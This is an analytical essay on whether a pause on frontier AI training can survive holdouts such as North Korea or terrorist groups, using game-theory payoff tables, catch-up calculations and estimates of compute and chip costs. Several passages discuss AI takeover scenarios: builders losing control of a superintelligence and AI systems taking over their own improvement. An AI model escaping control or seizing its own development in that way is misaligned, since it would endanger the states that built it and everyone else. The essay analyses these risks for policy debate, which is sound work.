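# Whether a pause on AI development can work when North Korea or terrorist groups would not comply

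## What a pause would stop, and the objection that some would not comply

A pause on AI development would stop or legally limit the training of AI models more capable than today's best. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop their largest experiments for six months. Opponents, usually with China in mind, reply that a pause restrains only those who obey it. This objection applies even more clearly to North Korea and terrorist groups, because they would probably not comply even if China did.

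Training a model means running large amounts of data through a program and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its answers improve. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. Both require compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Pause proposals target training and mostly leave inference alone, so a country could stop building new models and still use all its chips to run existing ones.

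### What a pause would bar, and whom it would bind

One of the more exact proposals, from the campaign group PauseAI (2024), would forbid training any general-purpose model that has more than a trillion parameters, uses more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or is expected to be more capable than GPT-4, unless the developer can guarantee safety. Newer models are already far more capable than GPT-4, so a pause adopted now would need a higher threshold. Otherwise, companies would be selling models that the law forbade them to build again. PauseAI also wants an international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve releases. For the longer term, it suggests limits on publishing training methods and on improving chips, because it expects training to become feasible on consumer hardware.

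A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban the construction of more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports, according to the Free Beacon's August 2026 article *The Perils of Pausing AI*.

These bans would affect a holdout, a state or group that rejects the pause or accepts it and cheats, in different ways. A ban on training would leave the holdout with any chips it has already bought. A limit on chip production would slow every buyer who depends on the same factories, whether or not they signed. Limits on releases would matter most to people who could never train a frontier model and depend on what others publish or sell.

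A pause can be unilateral, with one country pausing alone, or allied, with friendly countries pausing together. A pause that the United States and China both kept would cover the two countries whose models have recently alternated in the lead. A global pause would bind every state able to train frontier models, but not states that may gain that ability later, or non-state groups, which would not be party to the agreement.

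Proposed pauses also differ in length and timing. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a survey of an online debate held in September 2023, covers a fixed pause of perhaps six months, a regulatory pause that lasts until a licensing agency is ready, a total stop, and a "surgical" pause that the leading developers save for just before AI becomes dangerous. The surgical pause explicitly allows for a rival that does not stop. If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West could stop for a little under two years, spend the time on safety research, and still get there first. Those two years are the lag, meaning how far a follower's best available model is behind the frontier. Supporters of the surgical pause suggest generous margins, because it may be unclear how long the lag is or how close the danger is.

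Manheim (2023) reported in *What's in a Pause?* wide agreement that governments would not withdraw current systems and that academic research using them would continue. A pausing country would therefore keep its existing models and data centres, and it could switch chips from training new models to running more copies of the old ones. Its army, its spies and its nuclear weapons, if it has any, would stay as they were. It would forgo the next model. In arms-control terms, this is a freeze rather than disarmament. A freeze can still hurt, because a model that finds most software flaws today protects a country less once attackers have a model that finds more.

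### The objection from 2023 to 2026

The objection had taken its current form by the autumn of 2023. In the Astral Codex Ten version, if America pauses and China does not, China catches up while America makes no progress. The companies most worried about safety are also the most likely to comply, so they lose the most ground. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause in the September debate, thought much of the work would move elsewhere. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she predicted that illegal labs in pausing countries would use hardware in countries outside the pause, that the researchers least concerned with safety would go to work for labs there, and that governments there would court investment to leap ahead. Their progress would then limit how long the pausing countries could wait before resuming. Manheim wanted a multilateral moratorium but agreed with part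 of this. He wrote that a halt by one company or one country is not credible without assurances and gives an advantage to the least responsible actors.

The Free Beacon article states the objection most bluntly: "Unilateral disarmament does not work, especially for a country already under attack." It cites the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which did not deter North Korea or Pakistan, and Chinese hackers' attacks on Taiwanese government websites. The hackers used an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it and nobody can recall it. The article argues that with attacks this common, no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools. The Taiwanese case does not fully support this argument, because the hackers got their program with no pause in force, and a ban on training new models would not have taken any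 existing tools from the defenders.

President Trump raised this objection himself in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Trump answered the next day that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium, saying "China will overlap us". AP's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reported that Trump also said winning would help address the technology's risks.

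He also denied the danger itself. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* describes a phone call in which he called the warnings "a hoax". This objection is separate from the one about non-compliance, because it would count against a pause even if every country complied.

Trump and Johnson based their arguments on China, and the Free Beacon article mentions North Korea only as a nuclear precedent. Terrorism has come up more in arguments from people who favor slowing AI development. Amodei, for example, lists the misuse of AI for bioterrorism among the risks that call for a slower pace.

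### What the advocates ask for

Few of those who want restraint ask the United States to stop alone indefinitely. PauseAI says individual countries should pause now, above all the United States. But it adds that nobody can expect a country or company to risk its competitive advantage for long while others continue, so it wants a treaty signed by every UN member. The British peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath made a similar case in February 2026 for an international moratorium on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he also recalled that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said at Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same.

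The employees asked for less in their July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories are not yet asking anyone to slow down.

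Amodei went further in September, though not as far as a pause. His essay proposes pacing, in which companies take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators, working inside the companies, confirm it. This "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but he argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His plan begins with steps that one company can take, followed by coordination among democratic countries and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, sets out his conditions about China: restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against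 unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason was that authoritarian states must not build AI first. So the industry's best-known advocate of a slowdown accepts the objection as it applies to a pause. He instead proposes legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over their own improvement entirely.

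Objectors and advocates are therefore often arguing about different pauses. Most advocates already accept the argument against a long pause by the United States alone while China keeps racing, and that argument is much weaker against a pause that both countries keep. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is an exception because it would bind only the United States, though its export ban might also keep American hardware from others. Under a joint pause, the objection has to rest on whoever would still refuse, most obviously North Korea and terrorist groups. China matters in either case, because it could overtake the United States if America paused alone, and the other countries would need its help to enforce a joint pause.

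### Four premises

The objection joins four claims, and it needs every one of them:

1. Holdouts will carry on while others pause.
2. They can reach the frontier that the others have frozen, or pass it.
3. Grave harm would follow, which continued progress in the pausing countries would have prevented.
4. Nobody can deny the holdouts the means, detect their work or compel them to stop at an acceptable cost.

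It is easy to believe that some will carry on. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the American proposals fearmongering and said China had no plans to slow down. But he was responding to an American essay, and nobody had offered China equal terms. In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, Lee, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, describes a prisoner's dilemma: both countries would gain from joint safeguards, but each fears being the only one to slow down. Lee still sees a chance for cooperation, because the Chinese leadership cares about social stability and has its own reasons to control AI that could disrupt it.

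A holdout can reach the frontier by copying, but it cannot get far past it that way. It can download open weights, steal weights that a company keeps secret, or distil a stronger model. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier partly through smuggled chips and through American compute that they use in foreign data centres. Once the models at the front stop improving, a copier can shrink its lag towards zero, but to go much further it must train a better model with its own compute and researchers. Lee cites Stanford University's AI Index for a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026. This figure compares measured performance, so it does not show how many months the lag is or how well China would do with no American models to learn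 from.

The claim that a pause would do harm compares a world with a pause to one without, though objectors rarely spell this out. If North Korea obtained a model as good as today's best, it could do damage with it whether or not the United States had paused. The pause would be to blame only for damage that newer American models would have prevented, and there may well be some. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defence against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, and the Free Beacon article makes a similar point about finding and fixing software flaws. But continued progress also adds to what holdouts can copy, so it may increase the threat it is meant to counter.

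Even for China, the harm needs more argument than it usually gets. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes Amodei's September essay, which warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds this danger more asserted than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much, and for how long.

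Whether others could stop a holdout depends on how well they can monitor its AI development and restrict its access to chips. In *Can the world really control AI before it's too late?*, Oh is unsure that monitoring could work as it does for nuclear weapons, because private companies do most AI development and data centres are far smaller than enrichment plants. The point about size is doubtful for the largest training sites. PauseAI describes the supply of AI chips as highly centralised, and proposes to track chips, monitor energy use and inspect data centres. These are forms of verification, the measures by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. Anthropic, which does not want a pause, also relies on the centralised chip supply when it asks policymakers to tighten controls on the compute that Chinese laboratories can get.

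### Why a hostile state and a terrorist group need separate answers

North Korea has territory, a government, power stations and an army. It can buy or smuggle chips, build a data centre and keep a project going for years, so in principle it could train its own model. But because it is a state with these assets, other governments can also photograph its buildings by satellite, seize its shipments at customs, and bribe or threaten its leaders.

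Terrorist groups do not take part in treaty negotiations, and they often have no fixed location to retaliate against. Such a group is also unlikely to build and guard a large data centre, so to get a frontier model it would probably have to download, rent or steal one that someone else trained. The harm would then depend on uplift, which is how much better its members do a harmful task with AI than with the other means they have.

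A measure that works against North Korea can be useless against a terrorist group, and vice versa. An embargo on chips might keep North Korea from training a frontier model, but it would not affect a terrorist cell using a laptop and a subscription to an existing model. Rules on publishing weights and checks on who is using a company's models could restrict the cell, but North Korea could get around them by training its own model if it had the chips. A pause would also affect the two differently. If other countries paused, North Korea would be trying to catch up with a frontier that was no longer advancing. A terrorist group depends on models that others build, so a pause in the countries that build them would slow the improvement of its tools along with everyone else's, though it would not remove models that are already public.

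## Formal models of when one holdout can undo a pause

The argument that a country must keep developing AI if another country does rests on a claim about incentives. Game theory can test whether that claim follows from a person's other beliefs, above all about how dangerous advanced AI is. Most published models have only two players, usually representing the United States and China. Their numbers are assumptions, so they cannot forecast what will happen, but they can show the conditions under which a single holdout would undo a pause.

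### How fear of disaster changes the game

Objectors usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this game, two players each choose whether to pause or build. Each does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build, although both would have preferred that neither did. In a stag hunt, each player prefers to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. A stag hunt has two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where neither player gains by changing course alone. In one, both pause, and in the other, both build. Both players prefer the one in which they pause.

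*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, describes a model in which the perceived chance of disaster determines which of these games the players are in. Two equal rivals each choose whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, both get a payoff of 0. If only one does, it may keep control of its system and win at the other's expense, or it may lose control, which ruins both. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system affects the outcome.

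Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 10 points, losing costs 10, and ruin costs each side 90. If the chance of losing control is 5 per cent, a country that builds alone can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 points. The other payoffs follow in the same way (A's comes first in each cell):

| 5% chance of ruin | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

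This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B pauses, A gets 5 by building instead of 0. If B builds, A gets −4.5 instead of −14. Now raise the chance of ruin to 20 per cent and leave everything else alone:

| 20% chance of ruin | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A builds** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

A now loses 10 points by building if B pauses, so it would rather pause too. It still prefers to build if B builds, which makes the game a stag hunt.

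The switch comes when a lone builder expects to gain nothing, which happens when the chance of ruin is W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss from ruin. This threshold is 10 per cent if ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay was a reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who had argued that a country cannot retaliate with an AI it has not built, and that deterrence therefore fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model the threshold reaches 50 per cent only if ruin is no worse than winning is good. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the threshold, which depends on what a country would do if its rival had paused.

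Losing does matter once a country is unsure what its rival will do. With the payoffs in the second table, A should pause only if it thinks B is at least 44 per cent likely to pause. At a 12 per cent chance of ruin, just past the switching point, A would need to be 81 per cent sure. So a government that is barely persuaded of the danger needs much better verification than one that thinks the danger is far greater. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought in 2024 that any arms control close to superintelligence would be extremely unstable because a cheat could race ahead too easily. In a stag hunt, his objection is about how sure each side can be that the other will pause, and it would still be serious.

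Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the premises used to justify a US race to superintelligence lead to a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Those premises are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, a nuclear-armed rival about to lose its deterrent has reason to attack the American project before it is finished, or to steal from it. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a system able to defeat a great power's army would threaten the survival of the country that built it if that country lost control of it, and would put the few people who command it beyond the reach of domestic checks and balances.

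Their table gives each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is more than one in nine, which is why they say verification could be far from perfect. The figures only illustrate how states rank the four outcomes, so one in nine is not an estimate of how much trust a real treaty would need.

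Another of the paper's examples is more useful for thinking about North Korea. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. It therefore builds, because holding back is the greater risk. If the rival were instead a holdout with a 1 per cent chance of success, an assumed figure, the same reasoning would favour holding back, because building would be ten times as risky as waiting.

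### When the rival is already racing

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, found a similar switch for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically or militarily important tasks. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives A and the second receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of reaching AGI first.

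A country gains by accelerating if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, where A and B are the values of being first and second, x is a country's chance of being first if only its rival accelerates, and c is the shared cost. For example, if being first is worth 100 points more than being second, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 per cent, the gain is 30 points. If the shared cost is below 30, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is above 30, they can settle on mutual caution. When the countries choose repeatedly, each can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, but only if it can detect the cheating. The model fits a pause imperfectly because it assumes that one of the two countries will certainly build AGI. The countries can choose to develop it more slowly, but they cannot stop.

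Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of catastrophe no longer deters countries once a race is under way. Ruin would hurt the loser of the race as much as the winner, so it cancels out of the choice between waiting and deploying. In the tables above, if B builds, A loses 8 points by pausing at a 20 per cent chance of ruin, and it would lose the same 8 points if ruin meant losing 9,000 points instead of 90. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect a net loss, and finds that this region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. In Tan's view, smaller disasters along the way would not deter anyone either, but liability for unsafe deployment or an agreement to share the winnings could.

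This is a strong argument against expecting fear alone to end a race between near equals. But it takes the rival's acceleration as given. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes that and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The argument also assumes that a country adds no danger by building after its rival. In a comment on the LessWrong essay, its author notes that if the loser's system could also cause ruin, then above some level of danger each side would do best to pause whatever the other did.

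Tan's result does not apply to a poor holdout facing great powers that have already paused. Nobody would be about to beat North Korea to superintelligence, so its choice would fall in the left-hand column of the tables, where the danger affects the decision.

### Close competitors and distant ones

Another version of the objection is that the more countries and groups there are, the more likely it is that one of them will cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the oldest of these models, gives this some support. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each draws a capability at random between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. Enmity, e, runs from 0, where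 a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, all n teams choose the same safety level s. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. Against this, it runs a slightly greater risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. So safety falls as enmity or the number of teams goes up. With enmity at its maximum and µ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

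| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger in every row. The exception is when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own strength. In that case, the weak teams are the ones that take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing.

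In the model, more information also generally makes things worse. That may not hold for a pause, which requires each party to find out what the others are doing, because the teams in the model are already racing and have no way to agree to stop. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements that would move teams away from the equilibrium, and they warn that secrecy gets in the way of the trust such agreements need.

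It would be easy to cast North Korea as the extra team, and I think this would be a mistake in reading the model.

The extra teams draw their capability from the same range as everyone else, so the fifth team is as likely to lead as the first. When all capabilities are known, the leader's safety depends only on its margin over the runner-up, so a third team far behind doesn't affect it. By that rule, the United States and China hurry because of each other, not because of a country far behind them.

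*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard who each choose either to race, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if they win, or to pause for safety. Depending on the gap between them and how bad a catastrophe would be, both pause, both race, or they face a stag hunt, in which each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. In the remaining case, which the paper calls "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard races.

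For a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas imply that a mutual pause between equals is stable if both sides think catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. As the gap widens, this threshold falls for the leader and rises to about 4.2 for the laggard. A distant holdout is therefore harder to persuade than a close rival, but it is also much less likely to finish first. For example, if a laggard trails by 0.5 on a scale where racing gains it 0.15, racing against a paused leader raises its chance of finishing first from 0.7 to 2.9 per cent, and the leader still does better to pause.

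In this model, however, a leader that pauses can still win, so "pause" means something closer to a careful delay than a halt in training. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter.

### Weakest links and total effort

Economists have a separate way of analyzing how much one defector matters. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished goods by how individual contributions combine. The community gets the sum of all contributions for some goods, only the smallest contribution for a weakest-link good, and only the largest for a best-shot good. In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) applied similar categories to international problems and added mutual restraint, where states agree on what they should not do.

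Smallpox eradication is the standard weakest-link case. Every country had to eliminate the disease, and the last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, according to Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*. Some countries lacked the capacity to do this, so success depended on help from others. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, found that paying for this help was difficult even though the global benefits exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1.

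The objection treats the mutual restraint of a pause as a weakest-link good, which one builder is enough to spoil. This is right if the fear is of a superintelligence that escapes control, but only states that can build one count as links. Katzke and Futerman expect these to be well-resourced states with AI companies, data centres and chip plants. A country too poor to vaccinate was a weak link in smallpox eradication because the virus spread there without anyone's help, whereas a country too poor to train a frontier model complies with a training ban whether or not it signs. The number of states that could undo a pause is therefore small, though it would grow if training became cheap enough for more countries.

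A pause can also have the more modest purpose of allowing more time for safety research and for laws to catch up. It then looks more like a total-effort good, because the pace of frontier AI development depends on how much compute and talent the world devotes to it. A pause that covered most of both would provide much of that time even if a few small holdouts did not comply.

Terrorist groups fit neither description well, since they depend on models that others train. Their access depends on the least careful developer, because one company that publishes its weights supplies everyone, however strict the others are.

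Hirshleifer found that people underprovide weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods because nobody can shirk and still enjoy the good. This gives the problem the same structure as a stag hunt. But the result assumes that every party wants the good. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) added cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation to a model of the race and found that these risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. Fear of what holdouts might do can therefore make the leading states either more or less willing to cooperate.

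### How long catching up would take

None of these models shows when a holdout would catch up, but a simple calculation can. It assumes that the holdout starts G months of progress behind the frontier and advances at a fraction s of the frontier's speed before the pause. If the leader stops completely, the holdout closes s months of the gap each month, so it catches up after G/s months and then takes the lead. If the leader only slows to a fraction p of its old speed, the holdout catches up after G/(s − p) months if s is greater than p, and never catches up otherwise.

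The values in this table are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements:

| Holdout | Lag (G) | Speed (s) | Leader stops | Leader slows to p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near rival | 7 months | 0.5 | 14 months | 28 months |
| Distant holdout | 36 months | 0.1 | 30 years | never |

A near rival can therefore undo a long unilateral pause in little over a year, so the arithmetic supports the China argument. The distant holdout's lag is only about five times as long, but it takes about 25 times as long to catch up because it also progresses more slowly.

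The speed, s, is the least certain number. It might rise if researchers left paused countries to work for the holdout, as Belrose predicted, or if chips became much cheaper. At s = 0.3, the thirty years would shrink to ten. But s might also fall, because a holdout that had been learning from new frontier models could no longer do so.

A pause would reduce the leader's advantage even over the distant holdout. After ten years of a full pause, that advantage would have shrunk from 36 months to 24, whereas without the pause it would have grown to 144. But if the holdout's own speed is the same in both cases, it reaches today's frontier after thirty years whether or not anyone paused. The loss of the larger lead matters to the extent that better models would protect the leader.

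Whether a holdout invents or only copies matters more than how far behind it starts. Suppose a holdout that only copies gets every model 36 months after the leader. Under a pause, it reaches the frozen frontier within three years and stays there. Without a pause, it would have models seven years beyond today's frontier after a decade. Stealing weights could speed it up in either case, but under a pause there would be nothing beyond the frozen frontier to steal.

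### Many small chances

Even if each holdout is unlikely to succeed, the chance that at least one does may be high if there are many of them. If ten independent actors each have the same yearly chance r of doing what the pause was meant to prevent, the chance that at least one succeeds within ten years is 1 − (1 − r)^100. That is 9.5 per cent if r is 0.1 per cent, and 63 per cent if r is 1 per cent. Most people would consider both yearly chances small, so a claim that each holdout is "very unlikely" to succeed is of little use without a number.

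These are illustrations too, and they do not show that a pause makes matters worse, because a pause could raise r or lower it.

The ten actors' chances would probably not be independent either, since a drop in the price of chips would help all of them. If they always succeeded or failed together, a 1 per cent yearly chance would give a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one success over the decade instead of 63, the same as for a single actor. But a shared cause could also let all ten succeed at once, which the formula counts the same as a single success.

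The calculation also fails when a holdout gets outside help. A terrorist group backed by a state has a chance of success closer to the state's than to what it would have alone. An employee who leaks a model, or a company that publishes one, can make an actor capable overnight even if it had no hope of building the model itself. The catch-up formula also leaves out such sudden jumps because it assumes the holdout advances at a steady speed.

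A dangerous system would endanger the holdout as well, which works in the pause's favour but is also missing from both calculations. With a 20 per cent chance of ruin, a lone builder in the second table expects to lose 10 points, so a North Korean leader who accepted those figures would not build. But he might not accept them, and Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions of the danger among the factors missing from their model. The danger to the holdout also would not deter hacking with a copy of an existing model, because most of the damage falls on the victims. Some groups may not mind ruin at all. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but exclude them from their model.

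## What training a frontier model takes, and what North Korea and terrorist groups have

How quickly a holdout could catch up depends on the resources it has for training. The companies behind the leading closed models of 2026 have not published the compute, chips, power or money they used, so any comparison must rely on outside estimates for older models. One of the more complete estimates is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025.

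### What one training run used

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, estimated from xAI's often vague public statements that the training took 246 million H100-hours. An H100-hour is one hour of work by an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, the equipment around it roughly doubles that, and cooling and power conversion add a fifth. The average draw during training is about three quarters of the peak, so the training used an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At a rental price of about $2 per H100-hour, the chip time would cost $490 million. A second method, based on the price of buying chips and electricity, gave the same total.

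Mezha's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* puts the cluster at more than 200,000 Nvidia chips, some of them newer than the H100. The rest can be worked out roughly from these figures:

| Input | Grok 4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 246 million H100-hours | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Training compute | 3 to 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Calculated, with each chip at a third to a half of its peak speed |
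| Chips | about 200,000 | Press report on the whole cluster |
| Duration | about 7 weeks | Calculated, if 200,000 H100s ran without a break |
| Average power | about 250 megawatts | Calculated from 310 gigawatt-hours over 7 weeks |
| Money | $490 million | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Staff | unknown | xAI has not published a figure |

The closest guide to how many staff a frontier model needs is the list of credits that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023, which has a few hundred names. Excluding staff's shares in the company, research staff accounted for about a fifth to a third of the development costs of frontier models up to 2023, hardware for 61 to 76 per cent, and energy for only 2 to 7 per cent.

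According to Epoch AI, companies also use many times as much compute on experiments, failed attempts and models they never release as they do on the final training run. A holdout that followed published methods could skip some of that work, but it would still have to learn how to keep thousands of chips working together. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* found that, as of 2025, the power needed to train frontier models was doubling every year, so the best models of late 2026 probably took a good deal more power to train than Grok 4.

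### A patient holdout needs fewer chips

The $490 million is a rental price, which is misleading for North Korea or a terrorist group because nobody will knowingly rent to them. They would have to buy the chips. Financial Express' *China military-linked university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist* reports that a Chinese university under American export restrictions paid about $123,000 for two H200s in October 2026. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but about the same speed. At that price per chip, 200,000 chips would cost around $12 billion.

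A holdout in less of a hurry could do the same work with fewer chips:

| Length of run | Chips | Average power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 200,000 | 250 MW | $12.3 billion |
| 1 year | 28,000 | 36 MW | $1.7 billion |
| 2 years | 14,000 | 18 MW | $0.9 billion |
| 5 years | 5,600 | 7 MW | $0.3 billion |

These figures are minimums because they leave out buildings, networking, breakdowns and experiments. They also rise with the amount of compute a model needs. If we assume that matching the best models of late 2026 would take five times as much compute as Grok 4, the two-year run would need 70,000 chips and cost over $4 billion.

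No company would choose a five-year training run, because the model would be obsolete before training finished. Under a pause, a model trained that slowly would be much less out of date.

### What North Korea has

The best evidence about North Korea's chips comes from its own scientists' papers. The Institute for National Security Strategy, a South Korean state think tank, studied AI papers that North Koreans published abroad between 2023 and 2026, as the Taiwanese journalist 羅 (2026) reports in *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡*. The North Korean researchers had used three chips released between 2016 and 2018: Nvidia's Tesla P100, a server chip; its GeForce RTX 2070, a graphics card for gamers; and the Snapdragon 820, a phone processor. The institute's analyst concluded that North Korea has at least laboratory-scale servers and consumer cards, but not necessarily any large AI infrastructure.

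An H100 does roughly fifty times as many operations per second as a P100. A thousand P100s would therefore need about 1,400 years to repeat the training of Grok 4.

Published papers are a poor guide to a secret programme, because a military laboratory with better chips would have every reason not to mention them. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026) cites one anonymous source in China, who gave no quantities but said that state agencies were ordering top-of-the-line graphics processors, mostly for hacking teams and military research, and smuggling them across the border from Liaoning and Jilin. An earlier study by the same South Korean institute, described in Segye Ilbo's *국가안보전략연구원 “北 연구자들 엔비디아 GPU 다수 활용...군사용 전용 가능성*, traced a supply route that used Chinese middlemen, shell companies in third countries and cryptocurrency payments. The analyst warned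 that the more unauthorised chips flow to China, the easier it becomes for North Korea to take some.

North Korea cannot make up the difference with chips made at home. Chung Dong-young, then the nominee for South Korea's unification minister, said in July 2025 that the North had three semiconductor factories, according to Financial News' *Chung Dong-young "Trying to Create a North Korean Version of ChatGPT"* (2025). But a factory that can make simple chips is nowhere near able to make an H100, which even China struggles to match.

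Electricity seems to limit mainly how fast North Korea could train a frontier model. South Korea's statistics office has put the North's electricity output in recent years at roughly 25 terawatt-hours a year, of which Grok 4's training would have used a little over 1 per cent. Doing that training in seven weeks would be hard, because a single site would need about 9 per cent of the country's average output without interruption. But the two-year run needs only 18 megawatts, which a government that can put its weapons programmes first could find. The political scientist Kim, in *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, lists electricity and data alongside chips among the things North Korea lacks for building advanced models, but gives no figures.

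The evidence on North Korea's researchers is mixed. *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), published by 38 North, an American group that analyses the country, counted 161 North Korean publications between 2017 and 2023 that might involve AI. That ranked North Korea 145th of 160 countries, while China had about 860,000 publications. The count leaves out North Korean journals, and 38 North warns that the number of papers does not measure ability. North Korea certainly has talent. NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* reports that students from two Pyongyang universities took the first four places in a contest run by the American company HackerEarth, one with a perfect score. A defector quoted in the article said the difficulties were international exchange, internet access and high-performance hardware.

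The state also set up an AI research institute in 2013, and many universities have added AI programmes since 2018, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024). In October 2026 South Korea's intelligence service told lawmakers that the North had created a body to direct the development of AI for defence, according to Song (2026), in *국정원 "北, 국방 AI 기술 육성 총괄조직 신설"*. But running a cluster of 14,000 chips for two years is a skill people learn by doing it, not by winning coding contests, and North Koreans have had little hardware to practise on.

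### The stolen money

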